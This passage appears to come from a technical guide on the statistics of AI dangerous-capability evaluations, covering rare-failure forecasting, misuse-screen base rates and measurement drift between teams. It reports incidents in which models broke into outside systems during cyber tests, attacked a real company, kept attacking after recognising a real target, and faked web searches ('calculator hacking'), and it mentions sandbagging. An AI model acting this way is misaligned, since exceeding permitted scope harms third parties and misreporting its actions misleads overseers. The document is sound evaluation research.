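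This is why OpenAI wants reports to include the expected cost per success. A success can take time as well as money. If each attempt takes a month in a laboratory, a 5% success rate means an expected wait of 20 months.

A failed attempt can prevent later ones. Suppose each intrusion attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding, and each failure has a 20% chance of leading the defenders to notice and shut the attacker out for good. Even if the attacker could otherwise keep trying indefinitely, the chance of ever succeeding is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20) ≈ 21%.

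These calculations also fail if the 5% is an average over very different tasks. A model that always solves 5 tasks out of 100 and never solves the other 95 has a 5% success rate, but 20 attempts at one of those 95 would all fail. Readers can estimate how much repeated attempts would help only if evaluators try each task several times and report results for each task.

### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

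In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents of unauthorized access, which involved six of the 141,006 cyber evaluation runs it had reviewed. In September it reported a fourth, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The July review had relied on an AI agent to search for relevant transcripts, and the search had missed a set of them.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed them. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The rates below are calculated from Anthropic's counts, and the intervals treat each incident or run as independent.

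| What is counted | Count | Transcripts searched | Rate per 100,000 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents, July review | 3 | 141,006 | 2.1 | 0.4 to 6.2 |
| Runs, July review | 6 | 141,006 | 4.3 | 1.6 to 9.3 |
| Runs, wider search | 7 | About 481 million | 0.0015 | 0.0006 to 0.003 |

The rate per run is almost 3,000 times lower in the second search than in the first, although the models' behaviour did not change. Most of the added transcripts came from work that gave a model little or no opportunity to attack anyone, such as non-cyber evaluations and training. Neither rate is an estimate for a particular model, because the transcripts came from several.

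The intervals are also too narrow, because the runs weren't independent. All seven took place in one contractor's misconfigured environments, and four came from the same scenario and involved attacks on the same company. Once that scenario existed, a second attack on the company was far more likely than the overall rate suggests.

Dependence weakens a clean result too. Suppose a team's 300 clean runs consist of 30 runs in each of 10 environments. If ρ is the correlation between runs in the same environment and m is the number of runs in each, the 300 runs carry about as much information as

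300 / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, that is about 44 runs, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 7%. If the environment decides every result, ρ is 1 and the team has in effect tested only 10 cases. The upper bound is then about 26%. (The rule of three would give 30%, but it is inaccurate for such small samples.)

A failure that is rare overall can be common under particular conditions. Anthropic built a simulated version of the hacking task that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. Anthropic advises caution about these rates because the model directing the simulation was trying to provoke misbehaviour. The tested models also usually concluded, correctly, that the environment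 was fake.

The overall rate of harm is the share of runs in which the conditions arise, multiplied by the rate of harm when they do. If the conditions arose in one run in 20,000 and harm followed in 82% of those runs, about 4 runs per 100,000 would be harmful. A customer whose work created the same conditions in 1% of runs would see about 800 per 100,000. The low average from Anthropic's review would greatly understate that customer's risk.

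A single run is also weak evidence of good behaviour. In July Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that its newest model, an internal research model, had stopped its attack after recognising that the target was real. Researchers later restarted that model repeatedly from the same point, and it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the reruns. If its chance of stopping were an independent 5.5% in every block of ten actions, it would have about a 68% chance of stopping within 200 actions. If whatever kept it going persisted, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is closer to the truth.

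METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents, with access to transcripts from outside the period in which they occurred, so the count may change again. The case UK AISI reported in August belongs in a separate count because, as Anthropic notes, the model in that case had internet access by design.

### Forecasting failures that testing has not shown

Counting failures discards information, because a safe run may have come close to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses near misses to forecast failures that have not yet occurred. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so every query has an elicitation probability, the chance that the answer shows the harmful behaviour. If a model refuses a query 999 times in 1,000 and helps once, that probability is about 0.1%. Evaluators can estimate it by sampling many answers. They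 can also calculate the chance of one particular answer from the probabilities the model assigns to each word in it.

Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Drawing on the statistics of extreme values, they assume that for the highest scores

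ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

which is a straight line. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to find the score that one query in n would exceed.

Under this assumption, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. Then −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 3.9, so the forecast is that one query in 100,000 will have an elicitation probability of at least 2%.

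Even low probabilities add up. If users send n queries and the model answers each once, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

With 100,000 queries at 0.001% each, this comes to 63%, although no single query looks dangerous.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used small samples to forecast the highest elicitation probability in much larger ones. Forecasts for 90,000 queries based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. A factor of ten is a wide margin if a developer has to distinguish a 1% risk from a 10% one, but a count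 of zero failures would have given no forecast.

The method assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as real queries and that users don't adapt their queries to the model's answers, though determined attackers will. Because it relies on ten scores, it is sensitive to chance. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations of at most three orders of magnitude, so a forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion would go far beyond their evidence.

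### Later tests of forecasting

The method did worse on real users' prompts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied it to prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open models tested. In one example, chosen to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60. The test was very different from one for weapons or hacking, and the largest model had only 32 billion parameters, but forecasts that are too low make a model look safer than it is.

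Schwarzer and Niekum identify two assumptions that can fail. The highest scores may not follow a straight line, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The test may also lack a rare kind of query that appears in deployment, which makes the forecast too low. Suppose one query in 2,000 uses an unusual jailbreak. A test of 500 queries has a 78% chance of containing none of these, while 100,000 queries in deployment would include about 50. If the scores on ordinary queries carry no information about the jailbreak, fitting a better curve to them won't correct the forecast.

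Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tune the model to make its worst failures easier to forecast. In a game where the model had to protect a password, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. But a forecast for the fine-tuned model doesn't apply to the original, and a model might learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer. They checked for one version of this, in which the password leaks later in the reply, and found no leaks in the fine-tuned models they examined.

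Other researchers try to produce the rare failures more efficiently. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) repeatedly shift sampling towards partial answers that look more likely to end in failure. Such methods have to correct for oversampling risky cases because, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out, finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability. Schwarzer and Niekum object to methods that induce many failures because causing severe failures may be dangerous even in a test, and the break-ins during Anthropic's evaluations support this objection.

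Williams and colleagues compared forecasts of misbehaviour with the rates seen after release. As in OpenAI's test of GPT-5.5, new models wrote the final replies in earlier users' conversations, and the rate of misbehaviour in those replies was the forecast. Across three releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates.

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the test software and the product software. Overall, their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for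 the previous model. They were more accurate than that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and these 11 are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

They could expect to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if its rate was at least about 0.003%, which is also the figure the rule of three gives for 100,000 conversations. For rarer failures, they suggest deliberately sampling riskier conversations and correcting for the bias. But old conversations may contain nothing that would trigger a failure made possible by a new tool, so evaluators still need tests designed around specific threats.

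### When most alarms are false

Suppose a developer screens users' accounts for attempts to misuse a model. The screen's sensitivity is the share of misusers it flags, and its specificity is the share of legitimate users it does not flag. The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all accounts that belong to misusers.

The figures below are illustrative and assume that 2% of 10,000 accounts belong to misusers. In the developer's controlled trial, sensitivity is 90% and specificity is 95%. In field use, they fall to 70% and 90%.

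| | Controlled trial | Field use |
|---|---|---|
| Misusers flagged | 180 of 200 | 140 of 200 |
| Legitimate users flagged | 490 of 9,800 | 980 of 9,800 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 180/670 ≈ 27% | 140/1,120 = 12.5% |
| Share of misusers missed | 10% | 30% |

The share of alarms that are true is the positive predictive value. With prevalence π, sensitivity s and specificity c, it is

πs / [πs + (1 − π)(1 − c)]

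Even the good screen mostly flags legitimate users, because they outnumber misusers 49 to 1. Banning every flagged account would therefore punish far more legitimate users than misusers.

If a second check on the flagged accounts were as accurate as the screen and its errors were independent of the screen's, it would raise the share of true alarms from 27% to 87% in the trial, and from 12.5% to 50% in the field. But a second check that reacts to the same words as the screen will repeat many of its false alarms. Neither kind of check can find the misusers whom the screen never flagged.

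### Why accuracy changes with the population

A test's sensitivity and specificity can change with the group being tested, so adjusting only for prevalence can give wrong results. Medical researchers call this the spectrum effect. A test may look excellent when its developers compare very sick patients with healthy volunteers. In a clinic, it has to detect milder disease and distinguish it from other conditions with similar symptoms, so sensitivity and specificity can both fall even though the test itself hasn't changed.

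The fall in the table could happen for the same reason. Suppose the screen catches 95% of blatant misusers but only 55% of those who disguise their requests. If one misuser in eight is disguised, sensitivity is

(7/8 × 95%) + (1/8 × 55%) = 90%

If five in eight are disguised, it is 70%. Likewise, suppose the screen correctly clears 98% of ordinary users but only 78% of security professionals, whose legitimate questions resemble an attacker's. Specificity is then 95% if professionals make up 15% of legitimate users, and 90% if they make up 40%.

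A developer that tested a misuse screen only on obvious attacks and everyday conversations would overestimate its accuracy among skilled users. If the developer reported results separately for blatant and disguised misuse, and for ordinary users and professionals, another team could recalculate the detection and false-alarm rates for its own users. This works only if the screen performs about as well on each group as it did in the test, and attackers may invent a disguise that the test didn't include.

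A test that separates very weak models from very strong ones may often misclassify models close to a capability threshold, where a few tasks decide the result. If most new models are close to the threshold, the test's accuracy on very weak and very strong models will overstate its accuracy on new ones.

### When dangerous models are common

The warning about false alarms assumes a low base rate, which may be right for users but is often wrong for frontier models. Developers now often find that a new model has reached a capability threshold, or can't rule it out. If 60% of the models tested are over the threshold, about 96% of alarms from a test with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity are correct. With 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity, about 91% are still correct.

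An all-clear is much less reliable here than in the example with users. About 14% of the models the better test clears are actually over the threshold, and a third of those the worse test clears are. With users, the figures were only 0.2% and 0.7%, mainly because so few users were dangerous.

A developer tests only a few frontier models a year, so it has to estimate the base rate by judgment instead of counting cases. That estimate should depend on the threshold and on earlier models. If a model's predecessor was already over the threshold, a low score for the new model is more likely to reflect poor elicitation, a broken task or sandbagging than a real loss of ability. The developer should check for those problems before it relaxes any safeguards. If a test raises a surprising alarm at a higher threshold that no model has reached yet, the developer should check the result just as carefully,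 but keep stronger safeguards in place while it investigates, because a missed danger could do far more harm than a delay.

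## How to measure drift between teams and settings

A developer that gets a surprising result can ask another team to repeat the test. The second result is easier to interpret if the developer knows how much scores usually differ between competent teams. Chemists and engineers find this out for their own measurements by sending one sample to many laboratories.

### The interlaboratory study

The basic design comes from ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2025), part of the International Organization for Standardization's standard 5725. Each laboratory measures the same sample several times, independently and with the same method. The spread among one laboratory's own results gives the repeatability variance, s_r². The spread among the laboratories' averages, after a correction for chance, gives the between-laboratory variance, s_L². The reproducibility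 variance is the sum of the two:

s_R² = s_L² + s_r²

If results are roughly normal, single results from two laboratories should differ by less than about 2.8 × s_R in 95% of cases.

In an AI evaluation, the sample is a configuration, and every team follows the same written protocol. The 2025 joint hacking exercise supplies half of the sum for one open model, whose score on the easier tasks had a standard deviation of 5.5 points from attempt to attempt. Suppose several teams each average ten attempts, and their averages have a standard deviation of 4 points. Some of that spread is chance, so

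s_L² = 4² − 5.5²/10 ≈ 13.0

and s_R² = 13.0 + 5.5² ≈ 43, which makes s_R about 6.6 points. Single runs by two teams could then differ by up to 18 points without anything unusual having happened. If each team averages ten attempts, the limit falls to about 11 points. Further attempts can't bring it below 10, because they do nothing to reduce s_L.

In the 2024 pilot, the three institutes' scores on the GSM8K math problems had a standard deviation of 3.4 points before they debugged their code together and 0.9 afterwards. The first figure is the better guide to how much scores vary when teams work separately, since by the end the institutes had seen one another's code and results. Each institute published a single score, so these figures can't show how much of the spread came from chance.

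Three teams also give a very poor estimate of the spread. The 95% interval for a standard deviation from three results runs from about half the estimate to more than six times it. Here, the interval is 1.8 to 21 points before debugging and 0.5 to 5.5 afterwards. Because these intervals overlap, the better evidence that debugging helped is that the institutes found the faults in their code. With ten teams, the interval would run from 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. ISO has an annex on how many laboratories a study needs, but the AI field has only a few dozen evaluation organisations, and few of them get access to an unreleased model.

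The standard also includes tests for outliers. Cochran's test flags a laboratory whose own results vary too much, and Grubbs' test flags one whose average is too far from the others. Grubbs' test would not have flagged Singapore AISI's faulty first score, which was 1.12 standard deviations below the mean of the three. The cutoff for three results is about 1.15, which is almost the largest distance possible. In a small study, evaluators should therefore read the transcripts behind any odd score and exclude the score only if they find a fault.

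ISO distinguishes precision (how closely results agree with one another) from trueness (how close their average is to the correct value). This kind of study measures only precision, so it can miss faults that every team shares.

### Dividing up the variation

Evaluators usually want to compare several models, and a team's methods may suit some models better than others. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book on behavioural measurement, deals with this by dividing the variation in scores among its sources. In an AI evaluation, these are the models, tasks, teams and harnesses, and the interactions between them. For example, a model and a team interact if the team's program misreads the way that particular model writes its answers. The model then scores lower with this team than we would expect from its ability and the team's general strictness.

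For tasks with pass/fail marks, analysts usually work with the log-odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)). A success rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has log-odds of 1, and 88% has log-odds of 2. Suppose a study finds these variances on that scale:

| Source | Variance | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 1.0 | Differences between models that persist across teams and tasks |
| Model by team | 0.6 | Some teams' methods favour some models |
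| Model by task | 2.0 | Models are good at different tasks |
| Residual | 3.29 | Chance and everything else |

The 3.29 is π²/3, which the logistic model assumes for any pass/fail outcome. If n_t teams each run the same n_i tasks once, the reliability of the ranking of models is

1.0 / [1.0 + 0.6/n_t + 2.0/n_i + 3.29/(n_t × n_i)]

Reliability here is the share of the variation in models' average scores that reflects lasting differences between the models. The last column below gives the corresponding chance of ranking two randomly chosen models correctly, assuming normal distributions.

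| Design | Attempts per model | Reliability | Chance of ordering a pair correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team, 50 tasks | 50 | 0.59 | 78% |
| One team, 500 tasks | 500 | 0.62 | 79% |
| Three teams, 50 tasks each | 150 | 0.79 | 85% |

Running ten times as many tasks barely improves reliability, because it doesn't reduce the model-by-team variance of 0.6. With one team, reliability can't exceed 1.0/1.6 ≈ 0.63, however many tasks it runs. Using three teams gives much higher reliability with less than a third of the attempts in the 500-task design.

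This depends on the variances, so evaluators need at least a small pilot before they decide how to spend their budget. If the model-by-team variance were 0.05, one team with 500 tasks would reach 0.94 and three teams with 50 tasks each would reach 0.93, so a single team would be the simpler choice.

### Thresholds need absolute scores

A team that is equally lenient to every model raises all the scores without changing the ranking, so the formula above does not count this leniency. But a capability threshold is fixed, so the leniency can determine whether a model scores above it.

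Suppose teams' general leniency has a variance of 0.4 on the log-odds scale, or a standard deviation of 0.63. A model that averages 20% across teams would score about 32% with a team one standard deviation more lenient than average, and about 12% with a team one standard deviation stricter. If the threshold is 25%, the two teams would reach opposite conclusions about the model, even though they may rank models in the same order.

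To find the reliability of absolute scores, we add 0.4/n_t to the denominator. This lowers reliability from 0.59 to 0.47 for one team with 50 tasks, and from 0.79 to 0.72 for three teams. Variation in task difficulty also counts as error if the score is supposed to hold for other tasks of the same kind, because another set might be easier. It doesn't count if the threshold refers to one fixed set of tasks.

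### Evidence from agent leaderboards

In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) applied this theory to 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks. Most of the data came from nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which a group at Princeton maintains. The leaderboard covers 13 harnesses and 54 models, counting different reasoning settings as separate models.

On those nine benchmarks, reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking fixed pairs of model and harness, but only from 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking the models themselves. When the object is a fixed pair, anything the harness contributes is part of what the test is meant to measure. When the object is the model, an advantage that appears with only one harness counts as error. Five of the benchmarks show the pattern:

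| Benchmark | Tasks | Harnesses | Fixed pairs | Models | Models, with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing published research) | 45 | 3 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 65 | 3 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| τ-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | 3 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 165 | 2 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
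| Online-Mind2Web (web navigation) | 300 | 2 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Of the nine benchmarks, τ-bench Airline would gain the most from unlimited tasks, about 0.10. Online-Mind2Web has more than six times as many tasks as CORE-Bench Hard but is far less reliable for ranking models.

These figures support the argument for varying more than the tasks, but they don't measure drift between teams, because one group runs the leaderboard and the factor it varied was the harness. Teams that share a harness may agree much better than these figures suggest, and teams that also differ in how they set up machines or mark answers may agree less well. The nine benchmarks are also general tests of agents, so the effect could be much larger or smaller for hacking or biology.

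The estimates for single benchmarks are imprecise because each had only two or three harnesses. Hardy and colleagues also calculated how closely two harnesses agree on the ranking of models. For Online-Mind2Web, agreement was 0.151 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577). Most benchmarks pair a general-purpose harness with one that specialists built for that benchmark, so the results may overstate the differences between harnesses that ordinary evaluators would choose.

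Low reliability can also mean that the models are too similar to tell apart. In the worked example, if the variance between models were 0.25 instead of 1.0, the reliability of one team with 50 tasks would drop from 0.59 to 0.26 with no change in the test. Hardy and colleagues point out that their figures apply to the models they studied and would need recalculating for another group.

Absolute scores were less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks. In the pooled analysis, the harness effect common to all models had a standard deviation of 0.79 on the log-odds scale, about the same as the 0.78 for differences between models. The interval around the 0.79 estimate is very wide, from 0.06 to 1.74. If 0.79 is about right, moving from an average harness to one a standard deviation better would take a model from 50% to 69% on a typical task, enough to cross many thresholds.

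Hardy and colleagues also found that spreading a fixed number of tasks across nine benchmarks would raise the reliability of model rankings from about 0.44 to 0.75. This is useful for ranking models on general ability, but less so for a threshold on one threat, because an average over hacking and biology could hide a dangerous score in either. Evaluators could apply the idea within a single threat by taking hacking tasks from several independently built suites instead of adding more to one.

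### Estimating drift from few runs

Dangerous-capability tests are expensive, so a team may have only a few runs for some tasks. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from UK AISI, describes a statistical method for this situation. The method fits all the data in one model with several levels, such as runs within tasks and tasks within domains. Evaluators can add the harness, the testing conditions or the date of the run as further factors, and could also add the team.

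The method relies on partial pooling, which moves a group's estimate towards the average of the other groups, and moves it further when the group has little data. In simplified form, the weight on a team's own score is

w = between-team variance / (between-team variance + chance variance)

Suppose teams average 50%, with a between-team standard deviation of 5 points, and a new team scores 70%. If the new team made 10 attempts, the chance variance is about 250 squared points, so the weight on its own score is w = 25/(25 + 250) ≈ 0.09 and the estimate of its true rate is about 52%. If it made 500 attempts, w is 0.83 and the estimate is about 67%.

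Partial pooling gives sensible estimates on average, but it can hide a real fault in a team that has made only a few runs. Evaluators looking for drift should therefore also publish the raw scores and check how much their results depend on the prior, which is their assumption, before seeing the data, about how large the differences are likely to be. In one example, Luettgau and colleagues assume that differences between domains are small, around 0.1 on the log-odds scale. They had more than 8,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, easily enough to outweigh this prior, and their estimates were 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning. With ten answers in each domain, the same prior would have made the two estimates almost equal. An evaluator who used it to study a few teams could conclude that there was no drift simply because the prior assumed there would be very little.

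The example also shows how unequal amounts of data distort an average. A plain average over all the answers would be about 78%, because most of the answers came from the reasoning tests. The method's overall estimate is instead midway between the coding and reasoning results. In the same way, a plain average over several teams' runs would mostly reflect the team that did the most runs.

Luettgau and colleagues criticise developers' thresholds for treating a success rate of 24.9% as harmless and one of 25.1% as risky. Their method can instead give the probability that the true rate is above 25%. With 100 independent attempts and no prior preference for any rate, 26 successes give a probability of about 62%, and 24 give about 44%. A developer would have little reason to treat those two results differently. Both calculations assume the team adds no error, and allowing for differences between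 teams would bring both probabilities closer to 50%.

The code is available as the UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* package, which reads logs from Inspect, the institute's open-source evaluation software. Evaluators can also include the scorer as a factor, as Dubois and colleagues do in their regression for judge models.

### Showing that two setups agree

As with uplift trials, the lack of a statistically significant difference doesn't show that two teams' results agree. To show agreement, the teams need an equivalence test. Before the test, they choose a margin, which is the largest gap that wouldn't matter for the decision. They conclude that their results are equivalent at the 5% significance level only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies within the margin.

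After debugging, the US and UK institutes' GSM8K scores still differed by 1.6 points. If their published error margins are standard errors from separate samples, the 90% interval for the gap is 0.3 to 2.9 points. The gap is therefore probably real, but this result would be enough to show equivalence if the largest acceptable difference were 3 points, though not if it were 2.

Showing that two teams' results closely agree takes many runs. If both teams have the same true success rate, near 50%, each needs about 1,700 independent runs for an 80% chance of showing that their rates differ by less than 5 percentage points. For a margin of 10 points, each needs about 430. The teams need fewer runs if they use the same tasks and compare results task by task, because differences in task difficulty then cancel out.

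Luettgau and colleagues use a looser rule, which treats two models as equivalent if the narrower of their intervals lies inside the wider one. The rule sets no margin for an acceptable difference, and imprecise data makes it easier to satisfy. Suppose one team succeeds in 250 of 500 runs, with an interval of 46% to 54%, and another succeeds in 6 of 10, with an interval of 31% to 83%. Their results are equivalent under the rule, but the second team's true rate could easily be 20 points higher than the first team's. A better Bayesian approach is to calculate the probability that the gap is small enough not to matter. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) does this for pairs of machine-learning classifiers tested on several datasets. Evaluators could use the same calculation to compare two teams' results on several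 groups of tasks.

### Reference models and METR's change of software

Test results can also drift when the same team changes its setup and runs the test again. To measure this drift, the team needs reference models, which are fixed model versions that it retests whenever the setup changes. If a reference model scored 40% last year and scores 46% now, the 6-point difference must come from the setup or from chance, because the model hasn't changed.

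Teams need more than one reference model, because a change may help some models and harm others. The reference models should range from weak to strong, with at least one close to the threshold. Open models are the safest choice because a team can keep the exact weights, whereas developers withdraw closed models. But open models tend to be weaker than the best closed ones, so teams will usually want some closed models too, even if they can't keep them for long.

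METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows how to link an old setup to a new one. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, it also switched from Vivaria, software it had built in 2023, to Inspect. To separate the effects of the two changes, it ran five models on the old tasks with both programs, and three of those models on the new tasks with both programs. The table gives the 50% time horizons in minutes, calculated before METR corrected its curve fitting in March.

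| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | Not run | Not run |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | Not run | Not run |

For o3, the new tasks raised the horizon by 22 minutes with Vivaria and 41 with Inspect. Switching from Vivaria to Inspect lowered it by 16 minutes on the old tasks and raised it by 3 on the new ones. The tasks therefore mattered more than the software for this model, which agrees with METR's overall conclusion. If METR had run only the old tasks with Vivaria and the new tasks with Inspect, it would have seen o3's horizon rise from 94 to 119 minutes without knowing whether the tasks or the software caused the increase.

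All five horizons measured with Inspect fell within the intervals from the original setup. This is weak evidence of agreement, because those intervals include uncertainty from the choice of tasks, and both programs ran the same tasks. METR therefore also compared the programs task by task, and found that GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with Vivaria. It thinks Vivaria's harness, including its prompts, slightly improved these two models' performance. Only three tasks showed a significant difference, and METR found no systematic pattern among the outliers, so faults in particular tasks probably don't explain the gap.

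METR estimated new horizons for 14 of its 33 models rather than multiplying every old result by a conversion factor. A single factor would have made some results worse. On the old tasks, the five horizons were about 6% shorter with Inspect on average, but individual models typically differed from that average by about 30% in either direction. METR left out the other 19 models for reasons including that some were no longer available, some old ones needed major changes to the harness, and some had been too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend.

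The new tasks also shortened the estimated doubling time of the horizon for models released since 2023, from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and that the larger suite therefore measures a slightly different quantity. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but this is only limited reassurance because METR kept its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% on the new setup, and nobody knows whether those of the three older models would have fallen too.

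### Designing a study of drift

A study can't vary everything at once, so the organisers must choose which factors to cross. Two factors are crossed when the study includes every combination of them. For measuring drift between teams, the most important factors to cross are team and model. If team A tests only one model and team B only another, no analysis can separate the difference between the teams from the difference between the models.

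| Factor | What the organisers should do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Team and model | Have every team run the same three or four models | Separates general leniency from methods that favour one model |
| Tasks | Give every team the same ones | Differences in difficulty cancel out |
| Repeated runs | Ask for at least three per task | Shows how much of the variation is chance |
| Scorer | Have every team mark a shared set of transcripts as well as its own | Separates marking from running, with no new model runs |
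| Harness | Use one throughout, and a second at one or two teams | Keeps differences between harnesses from looking like differences between teams |
| Model version, budget, sampling settings, network access, safeguards | Keep them the same and record them | A change would create a different configuration |

Four teams running three models on 40 tasks, three times each, would make 1,440 runs. A second harness at two of the teams would add 720. If a run costs $10, the average in UK AISI's hacking tests with 50 million tokens, the total is about $22,000 before staff time. The estimate of how much teams vary in general leniency would still be rough, with a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimated standard deviation. Organisers could improve it by repeating the study with other teams and combining the results.

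Some teams won't have access to every model, so a full crossing isn't always possible. Partial overlap is enough if it links all the teams. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, many combinations of model, harness and benchmark are missing, but nine models appear on every benchmark and one harness covers eight of the nine. This overlap let Hardy and colleagues estimate the main sources of variation, but they couldn't separate chance from the most specific interactions because the leaderboard rarely repeats a run under identical conditions. This is a good reason to repeat runs, even when it means using fewer tasks.

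The teams should register their methods in advance and work separately until they have submitted their scores. They can then exchange transcripts, look for faults and run the test again. Organisers should publish the spread of scores in each round, because the first-round scores show how well the written protocol works for a team that has no one to ask.

With a shared harness, the study measures how well teams carry out the same instructions. To also measure how much elicitation varies, organisers can let each team use its own best setup in a separate part of the study. In that part, the highest score is better evidence of the model's best performance than the average, because one team's success shows what the model can do. But the highest score is also partly luck. If four equally good teams have scores with a standard deviation of 4 points, the highest will be about 4 points too high on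 average. The organisers should therefore rerun the winning setup on tasks it hasn't seen and report that score.

Two teams are too few to estimate between-team variance, but they can look for the cause of a gap in their results by running each other's setups.

### Scoring a team's proficiency

Once a study has established the normal spread, other teams can find out how well they run the test. Laboratories in many fields do this through proficiency testing, in which an organiser sends out a sample with a known value and gives each laboratory a score:

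z = (team's result − accepted value) / accepted standard deviation

By convention, a z between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and one below −3 or above 3 calls for action. The accepted standard deviation should come from earlier rounds or from the accuracy that users need. If it is calculated from the same few results, a bad score increases it and becomes harder to detect, as happened with Grubbs' test above. Singapore's first GSM8K score would have had a z of about −6, based on the other two institutes' average and a standard deviation of 0.9 points.

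For an AI evaluation, the accepted value could be a reference model's average score over many runs by an experienced team. It could also be the average of all participants' scores, but then any fault they share becomes part of the accepted value. Organisers should therefore have someone check the tasks and a sample of the transcripts by hand.

A team can get the right total by making errors that cancel, so organisers should also plant faults in some transcripts, as flex studies do with medical tests, and mix these with clean transcripts. They can then score each team on the share of faults it finds and the number of false alarms it raises. A team that finds 18 of 20 faults has a detection rate of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%, so a single round can identify only very weak teams. Each round needs new faults, because teams will learn the old ones.

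### When to validate again

Teams can often check the effect of a change without a full study by repeating only the part of the test that the change affects.

| Change | Minimum check |
|---|---|
| Statistical method | Recalculate old results from the stored data |
| Judge model or marking rules | Mark stored transcripts again and compare a sample with human marks |
| Harness or evaluation software | Run the reference models on the old and new versions |
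| Tasks added, repaired or removed | Run the reference models on the old and new sets |
| New team or operator | Complete a proficiency round before reporting results |
| A model that cheats, refuses or uses its budget in a new way | Read its transcripts, then check the scorer and the budget |
| Several months since the last run | Run known solutions and test the network isolation |

Drift takes the least work to measure when only the analysis changes, as when METR corrected its curve fitting in March 2026. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) compares the old and new estimates for every model, and METR didn't have to rerun any models. A change to the harness takes more work because stored transcripts can't show what a model would have done with different tools.

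Before making a change, the team should decide how large a shift in the reference models' scores it will accept, using the margin from its equivalence test. If the interval for the shift lies inside the margin, the team can plot old and new results on the same chart. If not, it should rerun the models that matter most for current decisions and mark the break in the series. The margin should be smaller for a model close to a threshold, where a shift of a few points could change which safeguards the developer has to use.
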